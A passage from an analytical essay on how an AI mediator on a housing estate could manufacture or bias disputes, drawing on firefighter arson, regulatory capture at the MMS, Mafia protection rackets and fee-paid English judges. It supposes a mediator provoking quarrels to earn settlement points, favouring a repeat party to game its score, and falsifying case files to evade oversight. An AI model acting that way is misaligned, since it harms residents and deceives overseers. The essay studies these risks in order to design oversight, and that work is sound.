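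After the Ragusa arrest, the Italian firefighters' union CONAPO (2017) called on the state to ensure that nobody could feel a financial incentive in work called volunteering. The request is reasonable, but no study appears to compare arson under pay per call with arson under fixed pay. Simply comparing volunteer and career departments would not settle whether pay per call leads to more arson. Most known cases come from volunteer departments, but volunteers far outnumber career firefighters, and many of them are unpaid.

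There is some indirect evidence that people light fires to create jobs. Climate-ADAPT (2016), a European Union website, summarises a survey of experts on the causes of fires in southern Italy. Seasonal workers lighting fires to get or keep work accounted for 8.41% of responses, and careless stubble burning for 13.99%. These are shares of experts' answers, not shares of fires. The economist Alessandra Canepa notes that studies of unemployment and wildfires have had mixed results.

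Workers on fixed pay may also have a reason to want fires next year. CNN reports that seasonal workers in southern Italy start fires to prolong their firefighting contracts. In 1982 and 1983, a group of eight police officers, firefighters and civilians set at least 163 fires in and around Boston, hoping to reverse budget cuts that had put hundreds of police officers and firefighters out of work. A flat monthly fee would stop a mediation company from earning more with each quarrel, but the company might still worry that an association would not renew the contract if its estate were peaceful.

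### An arsonist who investigated arson

John Orr was a career firefighter and the chief arson investigator in Glendale, California. In 1991 a federal grand jury indicted him for setting, or trying to set, fires in eight stores over three years. He was convicted in federal court in 1992, and in 1998 a state jury convicted him of arson and four murders. The victims, including a two-year-old boy, died in a 1984 fire at a home-improvement store. Orr received a life sentence.

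According to the U.S. Fire Administration, officials believe they might never have caught Orr without a fire at a craft store, where investigators recovered a fingerprint from a partly burned incendiary device. They matched it to him after searching almost 1.2 million prints. Orr had also written a novel about a firefighter who commits arson, and he told publishers in a letter that the real arsonist behind the story would probably never be identified.

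Orr's job was to investigate how fires started, so he could influence the records that might have exposed him. A mediator has a similar advantage if it writes the case files, including the record of who complained first. The fingerprint was valuable because it did not depend on anything Orr wrote. The housing association could get similar evidence by keeping a time-stamped copy of every message where the mediator cannot edit it.

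### Screening, training and pattern analysis

Fire services have put much of their effort into keeping arsonists out. The FBI and South Carolina's Forestry Commission each profiled the typical offender as a white man between 17 and his mid-twenties, from an unstable home, with a poor work record. Orr, a 17-year veteran in a senior post, fit this profile poorly. The Forestry Commission also had a 40-question test developed to score how closely an applicant matches the profile, though it did not intend the test to decide who gets in.

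Arson by firefighters is so rare that even a very good test would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose a test catches 90% of future arsonists and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. If ten out of 100,000 recruits will become arsonists, the test would flag nine of them and about 5,000 others.

The International Association of Fire Chiefs (IAFC) points to research showing that most offenders did not start setting fires until after they had joined a department, so a background check would find no earlier arson. Even a recruit with a record can be accepted. A department in Texas took one who had been convicted of burning a vehicle in an insurance fraud, because its system had translated another state's offence into a misdemeanour. He told the department that he had never committed a felony, and a polygraph showed no deception. The U.S. Fire Administration had no data on how much screening reduces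 arson, and Frankel writes that the attempt to identify arsonists before they became firefighters failed.

Without figures from a similar state that had no such programme, it is hard to say how much South Carolina's training for firefighters achieved. Arrests of firefighters for arson there fell from 47 in 1994 to 30 in 1995 and three in 1996, and the U.S. Fire Administration reports that people hailed the state's awareness programmes as an outstanding success. But more than a third of that fall came before 1996, when a statewide teleconference launched the training. Publicity from the earlier investigation may have helped, or 1994 may have been an unusually bad year.

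Pattern analysis has caught some firefighters who set fires. The IAFC advises chiefs to record the cause, time and place of every fire, and to compare any pattern with who responded. In one Missouri county, the fire marshal noticed that a series of suspicious fires formed a circle and told police to look inside it for a white car seen on a security camera. They found it in a volunteer firefighter's driveway. In Ragusa, the provincial fire command noticed the odd call-out records. Police then fitted GPS trackers, which, according to the Polizia di Stato's *Ragusa*, placed the squad leader's car at the scene of fires minutes before the emergency calls. These cases don't show how many offenders the method misses or deters.

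Several offenders gave themselves away by knowing about a fire too early. Gregg spoke of a call-out before anyone had reported the fire. King's colleagues grew suspicious when he insisted there was a fire none of them could see or smell, then led them to it. A volunteer in North Carolina had called in every fire he was charged with setting. On the estate, the association could check whether the resident or the mediator mentioned each grievance first. A mediator that often mentions grievances first may just be attentive, but those are the cases to look at.

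### Why most firefighters resist the incentive

If only one firefighter in 10,000 is arrested for arson each year, an incentive to create problems may not be much to worry about. Whether the same is true of AI depends on what stops most firefighters from setting fires. The likely reasons are conscience, fear of prison and pride in the job, although nobody seems to have measured how much each contributes.

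An AI mediator may have something like a conscience, because developers train language models to avoid harming people. A model that would refuse to start a feud might also refuse to drop hints that could start one. But conscience works best when the wrong is obvious. Hinds-Aldrich found that many firefighter arsonists think they are helping, because they burn grassland or derelict buildings and give their colleagues practice. "It's not really malicious," he told Frankel. If people can justify arson this way, an AI mediator should find it much easier to justify a friendly message asking about noise.

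Fear of punishment applies less well to an AI mediator. A firefighter who lights a fire risks prison, their career and perhaps their life, while a mediator that sends a pointed question risks nothing comparable. The operator can penalize detected misconduct during training, but how well that deters depends on the chance of detection as well as the size of the penalty. Sending a message also takes almost no effort compared with lighting a fire.

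Pride in the job makes most firefighters despise arson, but it makes a few want to be the hero. Developers can give a model a character and instructions that favour peace on the estate. If they then train it by rewarding settlements, the training may wear that character away, whereas a firefighter's sense of what the job is for isn't adjusted after every shift according to how many fires there were.

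### One policy, many copies

Firefighters also differ from one another, whereas an operator can install the same mediator on every estate. Each copy then follows the same policy, the learned rule that determines what it does in each situation.

Suppose training has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a policy that stirs up quarrels. If 10,000 estates each had an independently trained mediator, we would expect about one bad mediator, and very rarely more than five. If all the estates used copies of a single policy, the expected number would still be one, but there would be a 1 in 10,000 chance that every mediator was bad, and otherwise none would be.

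The chance would probably rise, because operators choose between versions. Suppose an operator trains 100 versions and keeps the one with the most settlements, and a habit of stirring up quarrels is enough to win. The probability that at least one version has the habit is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 1%, which is a hundred times the chance for a single version. The risk is higher still if training also rewards the habit directly. The operator also sends copies of the winner to every estate, whereas a fire chief can't replace a whole crew with copies of the firefighter who attended the most fires.

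Human offenders also influence one another to some extent. In most of the cases Hinds-Aldrich studied, at least two firefighters from the same department took part, and a group in Louisiana called its fires "parties". The Italian police report that some volunteers in Ragusa resented the busy shift while others wanted to join it. Bad habits spread between people, but they spread slowly and usually reach someone who objects.

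Copying would also undermine the kind of comparison that exposed the Ragusa shift. Its 120 call-outs stood out because other volunteers at the same station, covering the same area, had far fewer. If every shift had behaved the same way, each would have had about 120, and the fire command might have concluded that the area had a lot of fires. An association has the same problem if it compares twenty estates that all use the same mediator. It needs some estates with a different mediator, or none, to know how many disputes are normal.

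In other ways, copies are easier to deal with than people. A fire service cannot put a recruit through 10,000 simulated boring weekends to see whether he sets a fire, but a developer can run roughly that test on a mediator with simulated residents. The results apply to every copy, provided the simulation lets the mediator contact residents before they quarrel and the mediator behaves the same way with real residents. The developer can also repair every copy, whereas arresting Gregg did nothing to stop another firefighter who needed work from setting a fire.

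## Regulators captured by those they regulate

A firefighter who commits arson usually does it for his own benefit, but a public body can also go wrong because outsiders want it to. In regulatory capture, a regulator is steered away from the public interest and towards the interests of those it regulates. An AI mediator could be open to similar influence, because each party would like it to favour them and its overseer sees little of their exchanges.

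### Why an industry might want to be regulated

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry generally acquires regulation for itself, and that this regulation is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry could ask the state for money, but new firms would then enter and share it. The industry would usually rather have the state keep competitors out, hold back substitute products or fix prices. For example, Stigler reported that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

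Voters put up with this because each loses so little. Stigler estimated that US limits on oil imports cost at least $5 billion a year. Shared among roughly 200 million Americans, that was about $25 each, so it was hardly worth anyone's time to campaign against the limits or even read about them. The oil companies had far more at stake and could offer politicians votes and money.

Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. Lorries competed most with railways on short journeys, so he expected stricter limits in states where the average rail journey was short. He found this pattern, and also found looser limits where farmers owned more lorries and where the roads were better. The three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states for four-wheeled lorries and a quarter for six-wheeled ones. A government that cared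 only about the public would also keep heavy lorries off bad roads, so part of the result fits the view Stigler was arguing against. His strongest example is a rule in Texas and Louisiana that allowed lorries to carry 14,000 pounds if they served one railway station, but only 7,000 if they served two or more and so competed with the railway.

Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, although people now identify the article with the idea. A reassessment in ProMarket fifty years later put overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. But Stigler's practical advice does not depend on regulators usually being captured. He thought it was useless to preach to a commission that favoured the railways, and that reformers would have to change the commission's political support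 and reward its members "on a basis unrelated to their services to the carriers". For an AI mediator, that means asking whether any of the parties can raise or lower the mediator's score.

### A model of what an agency can hide

Stigler described what the state can do for an industry, but not what an agency can offer that industry when a legislature above it sets the policy. Laffont and Tirole answered this in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988; journal version 1991) with a three-tier model. Congress, at the top, wants the best result for society and decides what to pay. A monopoly firm, at the bottom, knows whether its technology is efficient. An agency between them investigates the firm and sometimes finds out.

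The agency can prove what it finds but cannot forge evidence, so it can cheat only by learning the truth and reporting that it found nothing. Only an efficient firm has a reason to pay the agency to do this, because Congress would pay the firm less if it knew the firm was efficient.

Suppose a pipeline costs $100 million a year to run with old equipment and $96 million with modern equipment. Managers can cut these costs, but they would want $5 million for the effort of cutting $10 million, and $1.8 million for the effort of cutting $6 million. Congress reimburses the firm's costs. If Congress does not know which equipment the firm has, it might also offer a $5 million fee for getting the cost down to $90 million, which is just enough for a firm with old equipment. A firm with modern equipment can pretend that its equipment is old, reach $90 million by cutting only $6 million, and collect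 the same fee, which is $3.2 million more than its managers would want for that effort.

Laffont and Tirole call this gain Φ. If *e* is the saving that Congress asks for, ψ(*e*) is the compensation that managers need for making it, and Δ is the cost advantage of modern equipment, then

Φ = ψ(*e*) − ψ(*e* − Δ)

which here is 5 − 1.8 = 3.2. The firm would spend up to this amount to keep the agency quiet. But favours are an inefficient way of paying someone. A bribe carries a risk of prosecution, and an official would rather have the price of a dinner than the dinner. Giving the agency something it values at $1 therefore costs the firm $(1 + λ), where λ is greater than zero. Let *s*₁ be the agency's income from Congress when it proves that the firm is efficient, and *s*₀ its income when it reports finding nothing. The firm cannot profitably buy its silence if

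(1 + λ)(*s*₁ − *s*₀) ≥ Φ

If λ is 0.6, Congress must pay the agency at least $2 million more for reporting proof than for staying silent, because 1.6 × 2 = 3.2.

Congress can also make the agency's silence less valuable to the firm. Suppose it asks a firm with old equipment to cut only $6 million, for a fee of $1.8 million. A firm with modern equipment could then pass itself off as the old kind by cutting $2 million. If managers want $0.2 million for that, the firm's gain falls to $1.6 million, and a $1 million reward is enough to keep the agency honest. But a firm that really has old equipment now costs Congress $95.8 million in all, when it could have cost $95 million. Laffont and Tirole conclude that the threat of capture weakens firms' incentives to save money, even if nobody ever pays a bribe.

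In this model, Congress sets the payments and the agency controls only what Congress learns. Outsiders can therefore influence the agency only if they benefit when it conceals information. If a factory pollutes in proportion to its output, environmentalists want it to produce less. Congress orders less from an inefficient firm when it is unsure of the firm's costs, so environmentalists gain if the agency hides what it knows. If the factory's task is to clean up pollution, environmentalists want Congress to be well informed, and the agency has nothing to offer them.

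Laffont and Tirole also consider information that nobody can prove. A firm serves two groups of customers, one cheaper to serve than the other, and only the firm and its customers know which. The more expensive group would gain by persuading the firm to lie. If the difference in cost is small, the best policy is to charge everyone the same price. This is a little unfair to the cheaper group, but it removes the reason to lie.

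### The Minerals Management Service

The US Minerals Management Service (MMS) collected the government's share of revenue from oil and gas. It also leased out the seabed and policed the safety of offshore drilling. These two jobs seemed to conflict, because more drilling meant more revenue to collect. Interior Secretary James Watt created the agency in 1982, after an independent commission found that the previous collector was losing the government hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

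In 2006 the Interior Department's Office of Inspector General began investigating the royalty-in-kind programme, a small part of the agency. The programme took companies' payments in oil and gas instead of money, and a confidential source had alleged that its staff were too close to those companies. Christopher Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* reports that the investigators accused 19 people in 2008. Nine had accepted many gifts, including trips, parties and event tickets, and two of the nine had also had sexual relationships with industry contacts. The Inspector General's *Royalty-In-Kind Oil Sales Process* (2008) adds that the programme had changed oil sale contracts without clear criteria, and that the changes appeared to benefit the companies improperly. By then the agency had largely corrected the practice.

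On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers and releasing an estimated 4.9 million barrels of oil. Many commentators connected the disaster with the scandal of two years earlier. Honigsberg (2011) argues in *Conflict of Interest That Led to the Gulf Oil Disaster* that making the MMS responsible for both collecting revenue and overseeing safety created a dangerous conflict of interest. He writes that the agency issued deepwater permits in violation of its own regulations, granted hundreds of exemptions, and let companies draft rules that suited them.

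The national commission that investigated the disaster called "failure of industry management" the "clear root cause" in its report, which the Union of Concerned Scientists quotes in *BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency* (2017). The Union of Concerned Scientists thinks that the industry's long exploitation of a weak agency also contributed. The two views are compatible, since a weak regulator can fail to stop a badly run company without having caused the bad management.

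Carrigan has questioned whether the safety regulators were captured. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) explains his argument that the misconduct occurred largely in the revenue unit, which was separate from the regulatory offices in location and function. The revenue staff worked mainly in Colorado and had backgrounds in tax and business, while the engineers and inspectors worked near the Gulf, mostly in Louisiana.

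Another, simpler explanation for lax regulation is that elected politicians wanted more drilling. In 1995 Congress waived payments on many new deepwater leases. In 1990 Americans preferred protecting the environment to economic growth by nearly four to one, but by early 2010 those who put growth first were ahead by 15 percentage points. Less than three weeks before the explosion, President Obama said that modern rigs "generally don't cause spills". The safety record supported his claim, because offshore operations had spilled only about 121,000 barrels in the 35 years to 2009.

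Part of Carrigan's case is weaker. He reasoned that if revenue collection had been undermining safety, congressional oversight would probably have revealed it. But by his own figures, MMS staff testified at 22 hearings that dealt substantially with offshore regulation between 1982 and 1995, and at only one between 1996 and 2009, which was mainly about drilling on land. With so little oversight in the later period, Congress's silence is poor evidence that safety wasn't being undermined. The distance between Colorado and Louisiana also doesn't rule out a conflict between leasing and safety, because the same offshore unit handled both.

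### Dividing the agency

A month after the explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the agency split into three. One office would collect revenue, one bureau would lease the seabed, and another would enforce safety. The revenue office began work in October 2010, and the two bureaus separated about a year later.

Carrigan found that this changed little in practice. The revenue staff had always worked apart from the others. The leasing and safety bureaus kept their headquarters in the same New Orleans office and shared a computer system. Planners listed 49 ways the two bureaus depended on each other, so that information would continue to flow between them. An official told government auditors in 2012 that staff could still "walk down the hall" to settle a problem with colleagues in the other bureau.

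This evidence concerns working habits soon after the split and does not show whether drilling became safer. Even a fall in accidents would be hard to attribute to the split, because the government also tightened its rules on well design and equipment, required companies to have safety management plans, and asked for $91 million more for oversight. Any of these changes could have affected safety more than the split did.

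Separation can also do harm. When Watt set up the MMS, he put the revenue collectors in a separate unit so that they would become good at their job. The collectors then had trouble getting production data from the people who managed the leases. For this reason, reformers in Congress before the spill mostly wanted to bring functions closer together.

*Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that the Interior Department finished merging the two offshore bureaus back together in July 2026, and that Democrats and environmentalists objected that it was reversing a key reform. *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (Northey and Stevenson, 2026) reports that leading lawmakers had already asked for an investigation because they feared weaker oversight. If Carrigan is right about how little the split changed, the merger may not change much either. But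 the bureaus had 14 years to grow apart, so the evidence from 2012 may no longer describe the division that the merger ended.

### How to prove capture

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) include the MMS among the agencies that commentators quickly declared captured. They consider capture a real threat but think people diagnose it far too readily. They compare the usual evidence to a quarrel that neighbours overhear between a father and son a few days before the father is murdered. The police should certainly talk to the son, but the quarrel is not enough evidence to convict him.

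They ask anyone alleging capture to do three things:

- say what policy would serve the public interest, in terms specific enough that someone could show them to be wrong
- show that policy moved away from this and towards what the industry wanted
- show that the industry acted with the intention of causing the shift, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

An industry's gain from a regulation is not enough to show that it captured the regulator. Stigler thought researchers should infer a regulation's purpose from its effects. But almost any policy makes somebody better off, so, as the economist Roger Noll warned, researchers who look for winners are nearly certain to find them.

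The revenue side of the MMS comes fairly close to meeting this standard. Companies gave gifts, and staff changed contracts in ways that appeared to favour companies, though someone would still have to link the gifts to the changes. The safety side is more doubtful. The American Petroleum Institute, an industry body, had long recommended that companies adopt safety management plans. The MMS began work on a rule about them in 2006, but the government made the plans compulsory only after the spill. Pressure from companies could explain the delay, but so could slow procedures and a Congress with other priorities.

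Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where regulation still does more good than harm, from strong capture, where the public would be better off scrapping or completely replacing it. They suspect that weak capture is common, and most of the agencies examined in their book had some protection against industry influence. A housing association that finds its mediator biased should therefore still ask whether residents would be better off without the mediator.

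### A mediator that leans towards one party

On the estate, a mediator earns a point when both sides mark a dispute as settled. Suppose a private company runs the car park and has 60 disputes a year with residents over penalty charges, while hardly any resident has more than one. If the mediator proposes fair terms, the company accepts 60% of the time and residents 90%. If the terms favour the company, it accepts 95% of the time and residents 70%. If the two sides decide independently, fair terms settle about 32 of the 60 disputes, and terms that favour the company settle about 40.

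The mediator gains eight points by favouring the company, even though no one gives or promises it anything. The gain comes from favouring the side more likely to refuse. Many residents will accept a poor offer to be done with the matter, whereas the company can hold out. Because the company appears in many cases, there is also more training data on which terms it accepts. A mediator trained only on quarrels between individual neighbours might also come to favour the more stubborn one, but it would have to work out who that was in each case.

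A party may affect the score in other ways. Laffont and Tirole list refraining from public criticism of an agency's management as one way companies influence it. The car-park company could give the mediator good ratings when outcomes suited it and complain to the operator when they did not. Residents with one dispute each would have little reason to organise a reply, just as consumers had little reason to organise against the oil quotas.

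This is an inference from how such a score works, and no experiment has shown a deployed mediator being captured this way. The risk also depends on the details of the score. The Habermas Machine, which counted each group member once in its simulated election, did not give minority opinions too little weight. The risk is greater in commercial disputes over deposits and refunds, because one side may be a business that appears in many cases.

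The biased car-park settlements would not be capture as Carpenter and Moss define it unless the company set out to cause them. For a human regulator, the requirement of intent helps to separate influence from coincidence. But a learning system can drift towards a party that never tried to influence it, so an association that waited for proof of intent could miss the problem completely. The association would do better to use the other two requirements, by writing down what fair terms look like before examining any cases and then checking whether residents get worse terms from the company than from one another in comparable disputes.

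The association could also limit the room for influence by setting a fixed scale of parking charges, with a few published exceptions. This would treat some cases a little crudely, as the uniform price does in Laffont and Tirole's model, but a mediator that cannot vary the charge cannot raise it to win the company's agreement.

### An overseer that depends on the operator

Like Congress, the housing association relies for its information on those it is supposed to oversee. The association sees a monthly report, but the operator knows how it trained the mediator and which versions it rejected, and may also know that complaints tend to follow the Sunday message.

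Collusion is harder to prevent when an operator reports on its own mediator than in the situation Laffont and Tirole studied. In their model, the firm has to pay a separate agency, and some of the value of each favour is lost in the transfer, a loss measured by λ. Here the operator is both the firm and the agency, so it pays nobody for its silence and λ is zero. If honest reporting would lose the operator a contract worth £40,000 a year in profit, the association would have to offer at least that much for an honest report.

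A large reward for admitting that a mediator provokes disputes would also make it profitable to build one that does. Paying an agency to prove that a firm is efficient does no such harm, because the agency did not make the firm efficient, whereas an operator can cause the fault it reports. Reducing what an operator loses by disclosing a fault seems more promising. For example, the association could promise that an operator who discloses a fault promptly will only have to pay for the repair, and that it will cancel the contract only if it discovers a concealed fault. Having someone other than the operator check for faults would also help, because the operator would then have to pay the checker to stay silent.

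An AI mediator can also mislead in more ways than the agency in the model, which can withhold evidence but cannot invent it. A language model can falsely write in a case file that both neighbours were content. This is another reason for the association to keep a record that the mediator cannot edit.

An overseer that depends on the operator for information could come to think like the operator. James Kwak, in a chapter of the book that Carpenter and Moss edited, uses the term "cultural capture" for a regulator's adoption of the assumptions and vocabulary of those it regulates. An association with no technical staff might ask the operator how many disputes a normal estate has, or measure success by "resolution rate" because that is the most prominent number on the operator's dashboard. Some of this reliance is unavoidable. The government's safety rules after Deepwater Horizon drew on practices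 that the oil industry had written, because the industry knew a great deal about drilling. It is hard for an overseer to use such expertise and still have a way to find out when it is wrong.

### Bias, entrenchment and provoked conflict

Capture can help explain why a biased institution survives. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president against seeking repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and he expected the commission to grow friendlier to the railways with age. Carpenter and Moss caution that his letter is only a prediction by an interested observer. But the car-park company could share the motive it describes. If the association considered dropping the mediator, the company that had benefited most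 would have good reason to defend it, and could point to all the disputes the mediator had settled.

Capture does not by itself explain why a mediator would start a quarrel. The companies that the MMS regulated had no interest in more accidents or more inspections. Carpenter and Moss observe that much of the recent alarm about capture concerns regulators who do too little, by leaving rules unenforced or weakening them. The mediator that sends the Sunday message has the opposite fault of seeking out work. It could be entirely fair to both neighbours and still have caused their dispute.

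Bias could still increase the number of disputes. If the car-park company finds that it usually does well in mediation, it may issue penalty charges that it would once have thought too doubtful to defend. Residents would contest some of them, and the mediator would earn a point for each one it settled. Although the company would start these disputes, they would count as manufactured because the mediator's bias made them worth starting. To detect them, the association would have to notice that penalty charges had risen since the mediator arrived, and check whether residents' parking had actually got worse.

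## The Sicilian Mafia and judges paid by the case

A buyer who can't tell a good horse from a bad one may pay someone to keep the seller honest, and a creditor who can't collect a debt may pay a court. Whoever is paid makes cooperation possible, but would earn less if people could cooperate without help. Sicilian mafiosi and the judges of England's common-law courts both made money this way.

### Selling trust where it is scarce

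In *Mafia*, an essay first published in 1988, Gambetta (2000) describes a Sicily where people could trust neither the courts nor the police. They came to distrust one another as well, which made trade difficult. A man with a reputation for violence could therefore charge people to guarantee that a deal would be honest. Gambetta's 1993 book, *The Sicilian Mafia*, develops this idea, treating the Mafia as an industry that sells private protection.

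His main example comes from Naples, where the counterpart of a mafioso was a camorrista. In 1863 a coachman complained that he had bought a terrible horse, which slipped on slopes, was afraid of bells and had just crashed into a flock of sheep. He blamed the jailing of the camorrista who had controlled the horse market, checked the sales and taken a tip from both buyer and seller. A year earlier, the camorrista had also helped the coachman pass off a blind horse as a good one.

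The seller also had a reason to pay, because a buyer who fears a bad deal may not buy at all. But Gambetta explains why the camorrista would not want to make every seller trustworthy. He couldn't check every sale, and sellers could benefit from the market's good name without paying for it. Worse, buyers might start to trust the sellers themselves, and then nobody would need him.

Gambetta suggests that the blind horse was sold to show what happened to people without protection. A mafioso, he writes, has an interest in "regulated injections of distrust into the market". Suppose a good horse is worth 100 lire to a buyer and a bad one 20, and both sell for the same price. If sellers cheat one unprotected buyer in twenty, a guarantee is worth 4 lire. If they cheat one in four, it is worth 20. The guarantor has to control the cheating, because his own clients must get good horses, and too much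 cheating would drive everyone else out of the market.

Tilly, in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), defines a racketeer as someone who produces "both the danger and, at a price, the shield against it". He contrasts the racketeer with someone who provides a needed shield but has little control over the danger. The camorrista did both, since he protected buyers from dishonest sellers and also helped cheat a buyer. An AI mediator could likewise settle fifteen real quarrels a month and provoke ten more, so proof that it does useful work would not clear it of racketeering.

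A mediator could also keep people dependent on it without provoking quarrels. Gambetta argues that a mafioso ties his guarantee to particular sales so that buyers credit him rather than the seller. If the mediator on the estate carried every message between two households, they might learn from each settlement to trust the mediator but learn nothing about each other. They would then need it for the next quarrel.

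### Doubts about Gambetta's account

There is little evidence that anyone spread distrust on purpose. The coachman does not explain why the camorrista let someone buy a blind horse, and Gambetta himself suggests a simpler explanation, that the victim may have been an occasional buyer who was not worth protecting. The sale would still have made other buyers nervous, but only as a side effect. Whether anyone meant to spread distrust matters less for an AI mediator, since a dispute can be created without anyone intending it.

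Another objection is that much of this "protection" was extortion. Gambetta accepts that the two are hard to separate. He quotes Leopoldo Franchetti, who studied Sicily in the 1870s and observed that the same payment saved a man from the mafiosi's hostility and brought him the advantages of their friendship. If so, we can learn little from a customer's willingness to pay about whether he is better off than he would be without the Mafia. A housing association should be similarly careful about treating heavy use of its mediator as proof that residents benefit.

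The sociologist Pino Arlacchi puts more weight on honour. In *From Man of Honour to Entrepreneur*, he writes that among Sicilian and Calabrian mafiosi, killing a rival in a struggle for supremacy showed courage and raised the killer's standing, especially if the victim was powerful. Some of the violence may therefore have been about rank rather than selling anything. The two accounts overlap, though, because a feared man can also give a more convincing guarantee. Gambetta's book, as quoted in Mises Daily, calls the ability to punish "crucial to the role of guarantor". An AI mediator can punish only if the association gives it the power to, for example by letting it issue fines or keep a public record of who breaks promises.

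The Mafia may also have begun by protecting people from dangers it did not create. *Private States and the Enforcement of Property Rights*, an economic study, finds that the Mafia first developed to guard land when banditry was widespread and the state provided little security. The study also shows how honest protection can do harm. A landowner who hires guards sends the thieves to his neighbours, who then have more reason to hire guards too. Each landowner gains by paying for guards, but together they can end up worse off. On the estate, a mediator that gave an advantage to whoever complained first would put similar pressure on residents to complain.

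### English judges and their fees

English judges did not need to threaten anyone to earn more from disputes. Klerman (2007), in *Jurisdictional Competition and the Evolution of the Common Law*, explains that litigants paid fees at every stage of a case, some of them directly to the judges. In 1797 fees provided 37% of the income of the chief justices of the two main common-law courts, King's Bench and Common Pleas. For ordinary judges the share was between 13% and 19%. It had probably been higher in earlier centuries, and was about 67% for the ordinary judges of those two courts in 1524–25. (Klerman's figures for two seventeenth-century judges exactly repeat figures for 1797, so they are probably a mistake.)

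By 1600 a plaintiff could take almost any case about property, contract or injury to the court of King's Bench, Common Pleas or Exchequer, and the defendant had no say in the choice. Klerman argues that the courts therefore competed by favouring plaintiffs.

He illustrates this with two courts. If both favour defendants, there are 50 cases and each court gets 25. If one switches to favouring plaintiffs, there are 100 cases and it gets them all, so the other switches too and each ends up with 50.

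The courts may end up favouring plaintiffs even if this reduces litigation overall, which could happen if people took more care to avoid being sued. Suppose two courts that favour defendants have 50 cases each, and the total falls to 60 once either court favours plaintiffs. The first to switch gets all 60, but when the other follows, each has only 30. The courts are then in a social dilemma of their own, and neither can escape it by switching back.

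One rule let creditors collect the same debt twice. If a borrower had repaid a loan but forgotten to get a written receipt or have the bond cancelled, the creditor could sue for the money again and win. The borrower could petition a separate court, Chancery, to stop the case. Both of them then had to pay fees there, so two courts could make money from a loan that had already been repaid.

The creditor's second claim looks like a manufactured dispute, since he would have had no reason to sue if the court had refused to let him collect twice. But Klerman mentions other possible motives for the rule. The judges may have sympathised with creditors as a class, or thought juries could not handle complicated defences. Parliament abolished the rule in 1705.

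Klerman reports that the philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought competition for fees encouraged judges to create slow, complicated procedures, which had more steps to charge for and could prolong disputes.

### What happened when the fees ended

In 1799 Parliament in effect took fees away from all the common-law judges except the two chief justices, who lost theirs in 1825. Klerman uses these reforms to test his theory. He took important cases on contracts and injuries from three modern books and found that plaintiffs won 69% of those from 1600 to 1798, but only 57% from 1800 to 1872.

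The timing is less convincing than these averages suggest. In the 24 years before the reform, plaintiffs' success rate had already fallen to 54%. Klerman attributes this to nine decisions by one court in the early 1790s, all cited in the same book. He may be right, but plaintiffs still did no worse just after the fees ended than just before.

The reform of 1825 had no visible effect either. Klerman attributes this to the chief justice being only one of four judges deciding each case. But the chief justices had earned more than four times as much in fees as their colleagues, so they had the most reason to change.

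He also compared all the cases reported in 1798 with all those reported in 1800. Plaintiffs' success rate fell from 56% to 40% in King's Bench but rose from 54% to 60% in Common Pleas. Such figures are hard to interpret because people who can guess which way a judge leans tend to settle out of court.

Acts of Parliament provide some further support. If the courts favoured plaintiffs, Parliament should have corrected them more often in favour of defendants. Before 1799, 41% of the relevant acts favoured plaintiffs, compared with 80% afterwards, although the later group contains only ten acts.

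Overall, this is modest evidence that fees biased the law. All these tests measure only whom the law favoured, so they are not evidence that fees increased the number of disputes.

### Adam Smith's defence of fees

Adam Smith thought competition for fees had improved English justice. In a passage of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that Klerman quotes, Smith writes that each court tried to attract business by "superior dispatch and impartiality". A judge who lives on fees has a reason to be diligent, whereas one on a fixed salary earns the same however slowly he works. Fees per case have the same advantage in mediation, where a company that charges a flat monthly fee could make money by ignoring difficult cases.

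Klerman replies that only the plaintiff chose the court. Plaintiffs liked speed, so competition probably made justice faster, but plaintiffs had no reason to prefer an impartial judge to a favourable one. Smith's argument is stronger where both sides must agree on the court. *Rivalry and superior dispatch*, a more recent study of the English courts, finds a large degree of consent in some areas of law.

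### Competing for cases on a fixed salary

Judges may want more cases even if they earn nothing extra from them. Klerman and Reilly (2016) call a court's efforts to attract litigation "forum selling". Their main example is the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas, an area with no major city or technology company. The court received 10% of US patent cases in 2010, 28% in 2014 and 44% in the first half of 2015.

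Part of this rise comes from a change in counting. Until late 2011, patent owners often sued many companies in a single case, especially in this district. In 2010 the district already had 25% of the defendants in US patent cases.

Klerman and Reilly argue that the judges attracted patent owners through procedure. A defendant with a strong case usually asks for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The district's judges ended 0.8% of patent cases this way, compared with 3.7% elsewhere, and they required parties in patent cases to get permission before asking for summary judgment. Patent owners could also more or less choose their judge by selecting a town from a drop-down menu when they filed.

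The judges earned a salary rather than a fee for each case, but they still seem to have wanted more cases for the interesting work and prestige, and later perhaps to help their towns. One hotel manager said that 90% of his business in one month came from law firms working on a single patent trial. Klerman and Reilly doubt that the judges foresaw such benefits to local businesses, but think the pressure to keep the cases coming must have been substantial once those businesses relied on them.

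Companies accused of infringing patents seem to have found the court less attractive than patent owners did. An accused company can sometimes sue first and ask a court to declare that it has done nothing wrong. In 2012 and 2013, companies brought 37 such cases against patent owners based in the Eastern District. They could have filed all of them there, but filed only two, while patent owners filed a quarter of their own cases there. The 37 cases are a small sample, but they are evidence against the court's defenders, who say that it was popular because it was quick, predictable and expert. Those qualities should have appealed to accused companies too.

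After the Supreme Court's 2017 ruling in *TC Heartland v. Kraft Foods*, patent owners could sue a company only in the state where it was incorporated, or in a district where it had a regular place of business and had allegedly infringed the patent. The Eastern District's share of cases then fell sharply. Its judges stood to gain as much from patent cases as before, but they had fewer plaintiffs to attract.

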